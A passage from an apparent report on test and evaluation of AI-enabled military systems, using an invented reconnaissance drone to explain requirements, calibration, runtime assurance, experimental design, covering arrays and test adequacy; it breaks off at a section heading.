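The stated conditions matter as much as the numbers, because an overall average changes with the mix of patrols. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises the Pentagon, argued that sampling missions statistically will not work for autonomous systems, because the relevant distributions are likely to be unknown even without an enemy. This is a strong objection to using a single average, but it is weaker against separate rates for open ground and woodland, which do not depend on the mix.

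A success rate also counts all failures equally, although missing a whole tank column is much worse than missing one vehicle. DOD's guidebook on AI-enabled systems notes that learned models may occasionally produce wildly wrong outputs. Developers can train a model to avoid extreme errors if they accept a somewhat higher average error, but someone who understands the mission has to tell them which errors are intolerable. A requirement for the drone might therefore add that the unit must never miss all the vehicles in a column of ten or more during a test.

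### Declared limits and what happens beyond them

An operating envelope is the declared set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The drone's envelope might cover open and wooded ground by day and at dusk, with visibility of at least three kilometres and no snow. Where testers don't know whether a system works, the envelope can restrict its use. For example, testers have not shown that the drone works in snow, so nobody may rely on its alerts there.

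But snow can start during a patrol, so the requirement also has to cover what the drone does next. It could mark its alerts as unreliable, keep sending video and leave the analyst to search unaided. Testers can check this by taking the drone outside its envelope and measuring how soon the warning appears. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing supports such checks. It requires the independent test dataset to include examples unlike the training data, and directs test agencies to measure how often a system performs unintended tasks.

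For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 already requires reviewers to verify, before formal development starts, that the weapon will complete an engagement within a time frame consistent with the commander's intent or, if it cannot, will obtain further orders or terminate the engagement. Planners need to check which version of the directive applies. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

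The main weakness of an envelope is that equipment cannot measure all its boundaries. An altimeter can show that the drone is too high, but no instrument can show that the enemy has started using a new paint pattern. Programmes can also make the envelope so narrow that the system nearly always passes. A detector that finds 95% of vehicles within its envelope is of limited use if only two patrols in five stay inside it. Planners can guard against this by setting a minimum share of expected missions that the envelope must cover.

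### Calibrated confidence and deferral

Many models attach a confidence score to each output. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right: of all the detections with a score of 80%, about 80% should be correct. To check this, testers group detections by score and compare the average score in each group with the share that turned out to be right. An invented check of 400 of the drone's detections might look like this:

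| Average stated confidence | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 88 | 88% | 7 points |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 5 points |
| 30% | 100 | 27 | 27% | 3 points |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of detections in each group, is about 6 points. The model is overconfident in all four groups, but with 100 independent detections in each, the margins of error range from 6 to 10 points. The gaps slightly exceed their margins in only the top two groups.

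Calibration matters most when the score determines what the system does with each output. Suppose the army wanted the drone to send its most confident detections straight to the commander and defer to the analyst on the rest. The commander would expect 5 wrong reports in every 100 based on the scores, but 12 in every 100 were wrong in the test. A requirement for deferral therefore needs a maximum error rate for the outputs that nobody reviews. It also needs a limit on how many cases the system may defer, because an analyst who can examine 30 alerts per patrol cannot keep up with a system that defers 80. Finally, it needs a fallback for when an enemy jams the link and the analyst cannot answer.

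A model can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated in the conditions that matter. If detections scored at 80% are right 90% of the time over open ground and 70% of the time in woodland, a test with equal numbers of each would show perfect calibration overall. A well-calibrated model can also be useless. If one object in 200 is an armoured vehicle, a model that gave every object a score of 0.5% would be perfectly calibrated but would not pick out any of the vehicles. Finally, good calibration on familiar images does not show that the scores will fall when an image contains something new.

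### Human baselines and expert panels

When planners cannot say what performance is acceptable, they often compare the system with people. The invented drone's plan compares the drone's results with those of analysts who watch the video without AI alerts. But DOD's guidebook warns that a requirement such as "detects targets as well as humans" is ambiguous, because it could refer to peak or average performance, and to the best human or the average one. Suppose ten analysts without alerts report between 55% and 88% of the vehicles, with an average of 72%. A unit that reports 77% with the drone would do better than the average analyst but worse than the best one.

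The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is more favourable to human baselines and recommends taking them from established training and proficiency standards. This removes some of the ambiguity, since a pass mark is a fixed number. However, an examiner who passes a human analyst on 20 images assumes that the analyst can also recognise a tank that is muddy or partly behind a tree, and testers cannot assume this about a model. People and models may also fail in different ways. If analysts miss vehicles roughly at random while the model misses every vehicle under one type of camouflage net, an enemy can exploit the model's failures much more easily, even if the average error rates are equal. Planners should therefore compare human and model results under each condition.

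For tasks with no single right answer, such as planning a supply route, a panel of experts can serve as the oracle. Panel members should judge each route independently, using written criteria and without knowing whether a person or a machine chose it. Even so, the autonomy guidebook cautions that expert interpretation may make evaluations less consistent and objective.

Test planners can measure how consistent a panel is, but simple agreement is misleading. Suppose two officers each accept 90 of 100 routes and give the same verdict on 84. Accepting routes at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The officers' verdicts would be a poor basis for passing or failing the route-planning system, but they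 might still help the army discover that the two disagree about how much risk a convoy should take.

### Relations between outputs

Testers can sometimes show that an output is wrong without knowing the right one. In metamorphic testing, they change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then check for that effect. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) recommends the method for vision systems that estimate body positions, because it avoids the need to label images by hand and can help show where a system stops working properly.

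The drone's testers could take 1,000 unlabelled images and make a mirror image of each. Mirroring doesn't change whether an image contains an armoured vehicle, so the model should raise an alert for both versions or neither. If it gives different answers for 60 pairs, one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, so the model has made at least 60 errors in 2,000 outputs. The true number could be far higher, because the test doesn't detect errors when the model is wrong about both images in a pair, and even a detector that never raised an alert would pass.

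The method also works for the route planner. If the planner's task is to find the quickest route and testers close a road, the new route should not be quicker than the old one. If it is, the planner made a mistake before the closure, because the quicker route was already available. Testers don't need an expert to identify the best route for this check, but they do need to choose a valid relation, which can be difficult. For example, darkening an image slightly should not change whether a system detects a tank in it, but if the image is dark enough, nobody could see the tank, so somebody has to decide how much darkening the test should allow.

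A related method, differential testing, gives the same inputs to several systems built for the same purpose and investigates where their outputs differ. The Department of Defense's manual lists it among the advanced methods that operational testing should draw on. It takes little extra work if a programme has two competing detectors. But two models trained on similar images may make the same mistakes, which this method would not reveal because their outputs would agree.

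### Proving bounded properties

Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose a simple detector computes the score 2*a* − *b* from two measurements of an image and raises an alert if the score is above 0.4. If *a* is always between 0.4 and 0.6, and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3, or 0.5. This one calculation shows that the detector will raise an alert for every image with measurements in those ranges, which contain infinitely many possible values.

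Real neural networks chain together many such calculations, with steps that make the output bend or level off. Verification tools therefore search for a counterexample, meaning an input within the allowed range that produces a forbidden output. If the tool rules out every counterexample, it has proved the property. Analysts might use such a tool to show that no brightness change of up to 2% would make the drone's model drop a particular detection.

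DOD's guidebook says that a tool called Neurify verified safety properties of a 10,000-neuron network in 2018, but that large language models are orders of magnitude bigger. It adds that most formal methods assume exact arithmetic, while many models run on low-precision approximations, so a proof about the mathematical model may not hold exactly for the software on the aircraft.

A more basic obstacle is that analysts can prove only properties they can define mathematically. Nobody has a mathematical definition of which arrangements of pixels show a tank, so nobody can state "the model detects every tank" in a form a tool could check. Formal methods are much more useful for the ordinary software around the model. Analysts could try to prove that the drone's control software never commands a flight path outside an approved area, or never discards an alert before the analyst has seen it. On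 those points, proofs would give stronger assurance than flight tests, provided the sensors and hardware behave as assumed.

### Handing over to a simpler component

Because a learned model will sometimes fail, engineers use runtime assurance to try to limit the damage while the system is running. They pair the model with a less capable but more dependable alternative, which can be simple software or a person. A decision module monitors the system and switches between the two. It may check whether the current input lies outside the range of the training data, whether the output is unlike any the model produced during training, or whether a tiny change in the input would change the output.

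An example with invented figures shows when this helps. Suppose the drone's model detects 95% of vehicles in suitable conditions, which occur 90% of the time, and only 40% in other conditions. A simple motion detector detects 70% in all conditions. The decision module switches to the motion detector in 80% of the unsuitable cases and, by mistake, in 5% of the suitable ones.

| Arrangement | Unsuitable conditions | Overall |
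|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40% | 89.5% |
| Model with a backup that detects 70% | 64% | 90.8% |
| Model with a backup that detects 50% | 48% | 88.3% |

With the good backup, the overall rate barely changes, but detection in unsuitable conditions improves a great deal. With the poor backup, the overall rate falls because mistaken switches lower it more than correct ones raise it. An army that feared a surprise attack in bad weather might still prefer the model with the poor backup to the model alone.

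Testers therefore have to examine more than the model. DOD's guidebook tells them to verify that the monitor recognises in real time when the model is undependable, that switching in both directions is quick and reliable, and that the alternative performs the mission adequately in the cases where it takes over. If the alternative is a person, they have to check that person's attention, fatigue and response time. They should also look for faults caused by interactions between the parts, such as a monitor that switches so often that neither component can do its job.

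The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook says that runtime assurance also lets testers explore risky behaviour more safely, because a recovery system can take control of the vehicle. But it calls defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time a significant challenge. A minimum height above the ground is easy to monitor, but a boundary that depends on speed, wind, terrain and the position of other aircraft is much harder. An error in that boundary could cause the recovery system to take over too late.

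### A testable requirement for the drone

"Detect armoured vehicles reliably" leaves almost everything open. A testable version for the invented drone could have these parts:

| Part | Possible wording | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Armoured vehicles that can move or fire; wrecks do not count | Commander |
| Task | The crew reports the vehicle to the commander within five minutes of its coming into view | Commander |
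| Envelope | Open or wooded ground, day or dusk, visibility of at least three kilometres, no snow | Commander and engineers |
| Success rate | On each type of ground, at least 80% without deception and 60% against nets or decoys | Commander |
| Confidence | 80% for each rate | Official who decides on fielding, advised by statisticians |
| False alarms | On average, no more than 30 alerts and two false reports per patrol | Testers measure how many alerts an analyst can handle; commander sets the limit on false reports |
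| Outside the envelope | Within ten seconds, mark alerts as unreliable and keep sending video | Commander and engineers |

Testers can contribute evidence on every row, but most of the choices require command judgement. Whether 60% is enough against nets and decoys depends on what other surveillance covers the woods and how much warning the brigade needs. A tester who quietly chose the number would be making a decision about the soldiers' lives without the authority to make it.

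If nobody makes the choice openly, the contract's terms may determine it by accident. DOD's guidebook describes a hypothetical chemical-attack detector whose contractor is rewarded for detections. Like the drone under the recall bonus, the detector could raise too many false alarms to be usable. The guidebook suggests that developers train several experimental versions with different penalties, so that planners can see the available combinations of detections and false alarms. The version that looks best balanced when these are plotted may not be the best one for the mission.

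Commanders can express their preference by saying how much worse a missed vehicle is than a false report. Let *p* be the probability that a detection is right, *M* the harm of missing a vehicle and *F* the harm of a false report. Reporting the detection is better on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a vehicle is 20 times as bad as a false report, the crew should report anything with more than a 1/21 (about 5%) probability of being a vehicle. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. This calculation works only if the probabilities are calibrated, and it ignores the analyst's limited time. It is still useful because a commander who asks for both very few misses and very few false reports has to say which matters more.

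These numbers will probably need revision. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) advises programmes to revise their metrics as they learn, because technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. The commander can revise the numbers between test events, but not after seeing the results of the test they apply to.

### A driving rule that is sometimes wrong

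CDAO has used the example of a driving constraint that is wrong in an emergency or in snow. Suppose a self-driving army truck must never cross the solid line in the middle of the road. If a child runs in front of the truck and the other lane is empty, crossing the line may be the right thing to do, so the rule itself is wrong. In snow, the rule may still be right, but the truck cannot see the line, and other drivers may have left tracks that don't follow it.

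An operating envelope works fairly well for snow. The army can exclude roads where snow hides the markings and require the truck to slow down, stop somewhere safe or ask a person to drive when it meets one. Calibrated confidence also helps, if the truck's confidence in its estimate of where the line is falls as the snow gets deeper. Neither solves the emergency of a child running into the road, because this also happens on clear, sunny roads well inside any useful envelope, and a human driver could not take over in half a second.

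A probabilistic requirement, such as no more than one crossing per 1,000 kilometres, would allow for emergencies without distinguishing them from mistakes. A truck that wandered across the line for no reason could pass, while one that swerved correctly around two children might fail. Comparing the truck with human drivers has the same weakness if testers only count crossings. An expert panel could review a recording of each crossing and decide whether it was justified, but only after the event. Metamorphic testing could expose some bad reactions beforehand. For example, if a simulated truck swerves around a child 20 metres ahead, it should still swerve, or stop in time, when testers move the child to 15 metres and change nothing else.

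Formal methods and runtime assurance could make matters worse if engineers applied them to the rule as written. A proof that the truck never crosses the line would also prove that it never crosses it to avoid a child. If the truck did swerve across the line, a runtime monitor enforcing the rule would steer it back towards the child.

A better requirement would rank the goals: avoid hitting people, then avoid other collisions, then stay on the correct side of the line. The truck could cross the line only if braking would not prevent a collision and the other lane was clear. Engineers could prove that the control software follows this order, and testers could check how well the truck detects people and oncoming traffic. The ranking would still need exceptions that nobody has thought of. The safest way to find them is to show the ranking to experienced drivers and try it in simulation before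 building a monitor to enforce it.

### Specifying limits instead of actions

Some engineers would object that specifying behaviour this precisely defeats the purpose of autonomy. An army buys an autonomous system because it cannot foresee every situation. If planners could write down the right action for each one, programmers could code those actions and nobody would need a model that learns.

The autonomy guidebook illustrates the danger with a team writing requirements for a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything. One version requires the arm to grasp the tool without contacting any objects, which is impossible because the tool is an object. Another lists the objects to avoid, but no list can include everything that might enter the workspace. If the team keeps adding detail, the autonomy designer has nothing left to design. If the team instead removes everything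 it considers untestable, the designer doesn't have enough information to know what the arm needs to do.

The guidebook recommends specifying what the system should do, but not how, unless the method is itself a requirement. For the arm, a team could limit the force it may apply to anything except the tool, require it to pick up the tool within 30 seconds in 95% of attempts, and require it to stop if it cannot find a safe path. Testers could check all three requirements without prescribing how the arm moves. They could also introduce an object the designers had never seen, because the force limit would still apply.

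This reply is convincing for many systems, since it is usually easier to say what must not happen than to list every good action. But an arm that never moved would stay within the force limit, so the requirement also needs a minimum level of performance. A limit can also be wrong, as in the truck example. The autonomy guidebook recommends documenting the assumptions behind requirements and leaving some flexibility for failures that nobody has recorded. Each limit should therefore come with its reason and the name of someone who can change it. If the drone's requirement states that snow is banned because nobody has tested the model in those conditions, a commander facing a winter campaign knows which test to ask for.

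## Choosing which conditions to test

Once a commander has required the hypothetical drone unit to report at least 80% of armoured vehicles on each type of ground, planners know what to measure but still have to decide where and when to fly. The drone will meet far more combinations of ground, light, weather and enemy deception than the army can test. Because the drone uses a learned model, planners also cannot assume that it will perform in an untested condition much as it did in the most similar tested ones. The conditions they choose to test therefore largely determine which weaknesses they can find.

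### Telling the effects of conditions apart

Design of experiments is a set of statistical methods for choosing test points. In a 2012 training course, DOT&E taught its staff that the key idea is to "strategically change factors & levels". A level is one setting of a factor, such as dusk when the factor is light. Testers vary several factors in a planned pattern so they can work out how much each one affected the results.

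Suppose the drone's crew flies only over open ground by day and over woodland at dusk, and reports 90% of vehicles on the first kind of patrol and 45% on the other. The trees, the poor light or both could explain the difference. Statisticians would say that the test has confounded ground with light, and no number of extra patrols of the same two kinds would separate them. The crew has to fly all four combinations, which might give these invented results:

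| Ground | Day | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 90% | 85% |
| Woodland | 80% | 45% |

Dusk lowers the unit's performance by 5 percentage points over open ground but by 35 in woodland. Ground and light therefore interact, meaning the effect of each depends on the other. Testers who started with open ground by day and changed one factor at a time would have measured a loss of 10 points for woodland and 5 for dusk. They would probably have predicted 75% for woodland at dusk, which is 30 points too high.

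Varying factors together also gives more precise results for the same effort. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example with four factors, each with a low and a high setting. Changing one factor at a time, with 20 runs at each of five test points, takes 100 runs. Running all 16 combinations six times each takes 96. Each factor is high in 48 of those runs and low in the other 48, so testers can estimate its effect by comparing 48 runs with 48 instead of 20 with 20. If the results are equally variable at every test point, this shrinks the margin of error by about a third.

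Testers should also randomise the order of the runs where they can. If the drone's crew flew all the open-ground patrols first and improved with practice, woodland would look easier than it is.

### Mapping performance or looking for failures

A commander deciding where to use the drone needs a fairly precise reporting rate for each kind of ground and light. An engineer trying to improve the drone would rather have a list of conditions in which it fails. Planners have to know which they are trying to produce, because the two can require different sets of test points.

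DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013) recommends factorial and optimal designs for estimating performance across the operating envelope, which DOT&E considers the main purpose of operational testing. For finding problem cases, it suggests combinatorial and space-filling designs, mainly during developmental testing. DOT&E also warns against operational tests that contain only the most stressful conditions. Such a test may expose faults, but testers cannot tell which of the combined stresses caused a failure or estimate how the system performs in easier conditions.

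This advice is from 2013, and each design depends on an assumption about how performance varies. Planners have to check whether that assumption holds for a learned model.

### Factorial and optimal designs

A full factorial design includes every combination of settings. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) applies one to AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. The researchers crossed six factors, including the agent, the task and the amount of reasoning effort, for 144 combinations. They ran each combination once and left repeats to future work, so it is hard to separate the more complicated interactions among factors from chance.

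A full factorial makes no assumption about smoothness at the settings it includes, because testers try them all. Its problem is size. Suppose the drone's planners decide that eight factors might matter and choose three settings for each:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Ground | Open, scattered trees, dense woodland |
| Deception | None, nets, decoys |
| Light | Midday, low sun, dusk |
| Visibility | 3, 6 or 10 kilometres |
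| Altitude | Low, medium, high |
| Vehicle | Tank, troop carrier, mobile gun |
| Movement | Parked, slow, fast |
| Civilian traffic | None, light, heavy |

There are 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations. Flying one two-hour patrol for each would take 13,122 flight hours.

Planners can fly a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations instead, but they then have to assume that some interactions are negligible. Take the four results for ground and light above, and suppose that camouflage nets have no effect. To save patrols, the planners add nets to the test without adding test points, using them for open ground by day and woodland at dusk but not for the other two combinations. The average is 67.5% with nets and 82.5% without, so nets appear to lower it by 15 points. The apparent effect comes from the interaction between woodland and dusk, which the planners cannot distinguish from the effect of nets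 with this design.

In an optimal design, a computer picks the test points that give the most precise estimates for a statistical model the planners have chosen. This is useful when some combinations are impossible or very expensive, such as heavy civilian traffic in dense woodland. DOT&E says that a second-order model, which includes the effects of single factors and pairs of factors, is normally adequate. Its justification is "sparsity of effects", the principle that a few single factors and simple interactions dominate most systems. For the drone's eight factors, such a model has 129 quantities to estimate: one baseline, 16 effects of single factors and 112 effects of pairs. Planners would need at least 129 different test points, or about 2% of the full set.

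Some evidence supports this assumption for the average performance of learned models. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) altered the inputs to five models, including one that detects objects in street scenes. They combined three kinds of change, such as scaling an image and altering its contrast, at several strengths. Then they used the results for one or two changes at a time to predict accuracy under all three. More than 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy, although this figure includes combinations the method had learned from. In the region with the strongest changes, where every combination was new to the method, the largest error in average accuracy was about 11 points. Errors of that size would matter to a commander who needs 80% accuracy, but the predictions are close enough to help planners decide where to test next.

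The assumption is much less safe for individual cases. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, asked four small vision-language models 1,500 questions about pictures. They degraded the pictures in five ways and the wording of the questions in five ways, each at four strengths, which gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations. For three of the models, between 21% and 29% of the questions answered correctly under each change alone were answered wrongly under at least one combination. Only about 0.3% to 0.5% of the answers to those questions under combined changes were wrong, so average accuracy still looked excellent. An average may be good enough for choosing where to fly the drone, but an enemy who wants to hide a particular tank needs only one combination that works.

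### Space-filling designs

Planners use space-filling designs when they don't want to assume a particular statistical model. These designs spread test points as evenly as possible across the range of conditions. In a common version, the Latin hypercube, testers with 100 points divide each factor's range into 100 slices and place exactly one point in every slice. Space-filling designs suit factors that vary continuously, such as altitude and sun angle, and tests that are cheap to run, usually simulations.

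Testers assume that performance at an untested point resembles performance at the tested points around it. Even for a smooth system, this assumption becomes harder to satisfy as the number of factors grows. A thousand points spread over eight factors are only about as dense as a grid with 2.4 settings per factor, and a million points are about as dense as a grid with 5.6. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook estimates that the possible conditions for an autonomous system could easily number in the billions or trillions.

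The guidebook recommends fitting a surrogate model to the simulation results. This simple statistical approximation predicts the outcome at points nobody has run, and testers can check it by running some of those points. If the surrogate predicts that the drone will detect 85% of vehicles at a new point and the simulation gives 40%, performance is changing too abruptly for the surrogate to predict accurately. Testers should then add points nearby and stop relying on predictions for that region. Good predictions are reassuring about average performance, but the drone could still fail under small ranges of conditions between the tested points.

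### Covering arrays

Combinatorial testing comes from software engineering, where a fault often appears only when two or three settings occur together. Testers use a covering array, a list of tests that includes every combination of settings for any *t* factors at least once. With *t* = 2, the array covers every pair of settings from different factors.

There are 28 ways to choose two of the drone's eight factors, and each choice has nine combinations of settings, so there are 252 pairs of settings to cover. A single patrol has one setting for each factor and therefore covers 28 pairs at once. Nine patrols would be enough if no pair ever appeared twice, but mathematicians have shown that this is impossible for eight factors. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, published tables of the smallest known arrays, from which the last column below comes:

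| What the tests cover | Combinations to cover | Smallest number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of settings | 252 | 13 |
| Every set of three | 1,512 | Between 36 and 42 |
| Every set of four | 5,670 | Between 108 and 141 |

Testers do not have to construct the arrays themselves, because the US standards institute NIST (2008) publishes ready-made ones.

Thirteen patrols can cover every pair of settings, compared with 6,561 to cover every full combination, but they can still miss failures. If all 13 succeed, testers know that no pair of listed settings always causes failure. They have not ruled out failures that need three settings, because 13 patrols can include at most 728 of the 1,512 sets of three. They may also miss failures that happen only some of the time. At least 140 of the pairs appear in only one patrol, and if a pair causes failure three times in ten, a single patrol has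 a 70% chance of missing it. The patrol that covers dense woodland and nets also uses only one wood and one kind of net, so its result may not apply to others.

Testers also cannot use the 13 results to estimate performance across the envelope. Even a model with no interactions has 17 quantities to estimate for these factors, more than 13 results can determine. DOT&E considers covering arrays inappropriate for this purpose in most cases. They are better suited to tests that give the same result every time, such as running a detector with fixed parameters on stored images.

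Combinatorial testing assumes that most failures are triggered by a combination of only a few factors, and that each setting represents all the conditions it covers. It does not assume that performance varies smoothly between settings. The original evidence for the first assumption came from conventional software; NIST cites a 2004 study of faults in a large distributed database system. Either assumption may fail for a learned model, which may depend on many features of an image at once and may respond differently to two scenes that both count as "low sun".

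Wan and Wang tested how well pairwise arrays find failures in learned models. They looked for questions that survived every single change but failed under some combination, and allowed 25 tests per question:

| How testers chose the 25 tests | Share of vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| At random | 40–46% |
| Pairwise covering arrays | 51–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 61–68% |

The arrays were better than random choice but worse than starting with the most severe conditions. Wan and Wang conclude that covering pairs and discovering failures are "distinct objectives". But testing only severe conditions also missed some failures. For the two most accurate models, 11% to 14% of the questions that passed every change on its own and all 25 of the strongest combinations failed under a milder combination. A drone that finds tanks in the worst weather on the range could therefore miss them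 in moderate haze.

### Using early results to choose later points

In a sequential design, testers run a few tests and use the results to choose the next ones. Suppose the drone detects vehicles well from 1 kilometre up and badly from 5. Testers could try 3 kilometres, then 2 or 4 depending on the result, and keep halving the interval. Four tests would narrow the height at which detection becomes poor to a 250-metre range, whereas testing every 250 metres between the two heights would take 15.

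This search assumes that performance falls off once and does not recover. If the model also fails in a narrow band around 1.5 kilometres, perhaps because vehicles at that distance are an unusual size in the image, the testers might never test there. They can reduce this risk by reserving some tests for distances that the early results give no reason to check. They also need to repeat the tests close to the boundary, because one lucky detection could send the search in the wrong direction.

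Testers can also learn from earlier versions of a system or from similar ones. Wan and Wang ranked combinations by how often they had defeated the other three models, then tried them in that order on the fourth, using different pictures. With 25 tests per question, this method found between 66% and 80% of the vulnerable questions, more than any method in the table above. Its advantage was greater with only ten tests, when it found about 70% for the two most accurate models, compared with about 30% when the strongest changes were tried first. Building the ranking from nothing takes a lot of testing, but a programme that keeps full records of its tests will already have most of the data when the developer delivers the next version. However, retraining may have removed the old weaknesses and introduced new ones elsewhere.

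A team must complete an approved operational test plan or get agreement to change it, and a sequential design has to fit that rule. Planners can write the method for choosing later test points, and the limits on its use, into the plan. The final analysis also has to correct the average for the extra patrols flown where the drone was doing badly.

### Automated search for failures

When it is practical to run thousands of tests, a program can look for failures without a fixed list of test points. The simplest method is fuzz testing, which generates large numbers of random or slightly corrupted inputs and records those that cause problems. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing lists fuzz testing and combinatorial testing among the advances that testers should draw on.

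More directed methods use a score to decide what to try next. Suppose the drone's model raises an alert when its confidence is above 50%, and its confidence is 70% for a simulated tank under a net. The program tries several small changes to the scene, such as lowering the sun or turning the tank, and keeps whichever lowers the confidence most. It repeats this until the confidence falls below 50% and the model misses the tank. Testers can then compare the scenes on either side of the threshold to see what caused the miss.

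Directed search works only if performance changes gradually enough for the score to guide the search toward failures. Learned models often change this gradually when pixels are altered very slightly, which is why attackers can craft deceptive images so efficiently. They may not do so when the scene changes. If the confidence drops from 90% to 10% when the tank moves behind a different tree, the earlier scores give no indication that a failure is near. Starting the search from many different scenes helps, but doesn't guarantee that it will find every failure.

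The results are also a poor guide to how often the system will fail in service. If a program finds 300 failures in 10,000 simulated scenes, the failure rate in service is not 3%, because the program was designed to search for scenes that cause failures. Some of the scenes may also be impossible in reality. The autonomy guidebook recommends alternating between many simulated cases and a few realistic tests, so testers should recreate some of the failures on the range before asking engineers to fix them.

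### The factors nobody lists

All of these methods start from a list of factors or a way of generating scenes, and none can show whether something important is missing from it. In its 2013 advice, DOT&E treats the choice of measures, factors and settings as more fundamental than any statistical calculation, but concedes that these choices are "inherently difficult to quantify" and depend on expertise. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) likewise concludes that the effectiveness of combinatorial testing depends on how testers describe the inputs. Lugo and Davis note that the core policies for software programmes are not very specific about how to characterise an operating envelope.

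For older weapons, experts could usually draw up a reasonable list of conditions to test. DOT&E's example list for a precision-guided weapon attacking land targets includes terrain, the target's orientation and contrast with the background, the height of the sun, camouflage and jamming. Engineers knew how the weapon's sensor worked and could explain why each of these might matter. DOT&E's planning guidance called for testers to refine such lists using earlier tests and the mission.

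A learned model may depend on conditions that nobody has identified. The manual on operational testing says that AI models commonly have "difficult-to-anticipate dependencies" on operating conditions. Suppose that nearly all the tanks in the drone's training images had just driven across soft ground, and that the model learned to identify tanks by the tracks they left. On the test range, soldiers drive every vehicle into position shortly before the patrol, so every vehicle leaves fresh tracks. The drone could pass in all 6,561 combinations and then miss enemy tanks parked on a road. A larger test of the same kind would not expose this flaw, and would make the testers more confident that the drone works.

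Wan and Wang's results suggest that missing factors matter in practice, because failures were concentrated in particular questions. For the two most accurate models, about a fifth of the questions that survived each change on its own failed under two or more combinations of changes, roughly five times as many as if every question had been equally vulnerable. Something about those pictures or questions, other than the changes the researchers chose to vary, made them fragile.

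### Ways to find missing factors

Testers can compare the training data with the conditions in which the system will work. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) measures the difference between two datasets by the combinations of features that appear in one but not the other. In its example, a northern dataset contained 98% of the combinations in a southern one, but the southern dataset contained only 88% of those in the northern one. Consistent with this difference, performance fell when a model was moved from the southern region to the northern one. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) uses similar measures to pick sets of handwritten digits that were hard for a model. The method does not require access to the model, which helps when the contractor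 owns it.

If the drone's training data contain no decoys at dusk, testers should try decoys at dusk. But they can compare the training data with the test range only on features that somebody has labelled. If nobody recorded whether each image shows tracks, the two could differ in this respect and still look well matched. Results on images of simple digits are also weak evidence of how the method would work on battlefield video.

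Developers' records, such as the data cards that the test strategy must include, may reveal what the labels leave out. The manual also lets testers use data from the training phase to decide what to test. A note that the contractor filmed every tank during a driving exercise would be a strong hint that tracks might matter. But testers may struggle to obtain such details. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many methods from AI research are inadequate for defence programmes because separate organisations develop and test the systems. The developers may also have overlooked the tracks, so asking them for the images that the model got wrong during training is probably more useful than asking which factors matter.

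Explanation tools are meant to identify what a model is using. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes one that works with concepts a person can recognise. An abductive explanation is a small set of concepts that is enough to produce the model's output, and a contrastive explanation is a small set that would alter the output if changed. The researchers applied the tool to 12 behaviours of three vision models and gave examples of how it could help analysts. If it named "tracks" for many of the drone's detections, testers would have a new factor to investigate. But the tool can name only concepts in its vocabulary, and the three models were ordinary research models, so testers should treat its explanations as suggestions to check by experiment.

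Testers usually check this with a screening experiment, in which they try each of a long list of suspected factors at a few settings and drop the ones that seem to make no difference. DOT&E recommends doing this before the initial operational test. For the drone, testers could edit the tracks out of 500 images and see how many detections disappear. The main risk is dropping a factor that matters only in combination with another. Arif and colleagues propose a simple check for such interactions. If a model is right 90% of the time with one change and 80% with another, and the two act independently, it should be right 72% of the time with both. If it is right much less often than that, the changes interact and testers should keep both factors.

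Screening still depends on somebody having suspected the factor. Testers are more likely to find an unsuspected one if they let unlisted conditions vary. They could use several woods instead of one, borrow vehicles from different units, and leave some tanks in place for a week before a patrol. An analyst can then look through the images, including those from any patrols that planners have kept for randomly drawn conditions, for features that the drone's failures share and its successes lack.

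Testers can sometimes add a suspected factor without running more patrols. If they suspect that tracks matter and add them as a ninth factor, with settings of none, old and fresh, the number of combinations triples to 19,683, but 13 patrols are still enough to cover every pair of settings, according to the tables by Colbourn and colleagues. Planners who use covering arrays to look for failures therefore have little reason to leave out a plausible factor, provided they can control it on the range.

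## Deciding how much testing is enough

After choosing the test conditions, planners must decide how many trials to run and when to stop. Statisticians can calculate a test's precision, which is how closely it measures a success rate in the conditions tested. Test adequacy, the degree to which the tests are sufficient for the conclusion drawn from them, is harder to establish. Suppose the invented drone's unit flew 1,000 patrols over open ground at midday, each past one tank, and reported 900 of the tanks. The margin of error would be only about 2 percentage points, but the result would be almost useless to a brigade about to fight in woodland. The brigade's commander might learn more from 20 patrols over similar woodland, even with a margin of error of 20 points.

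Alexander (2023), in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, listed "defining test adequacy" among DOT&E's research priorities. The briefing also identified the risk that the armed services would field AI-enabled systems before testers could define and carry out adequate tests. The manual on these systems came out 14 months later and left each test agency to define adequacy for itself.

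### The zero-failure rule

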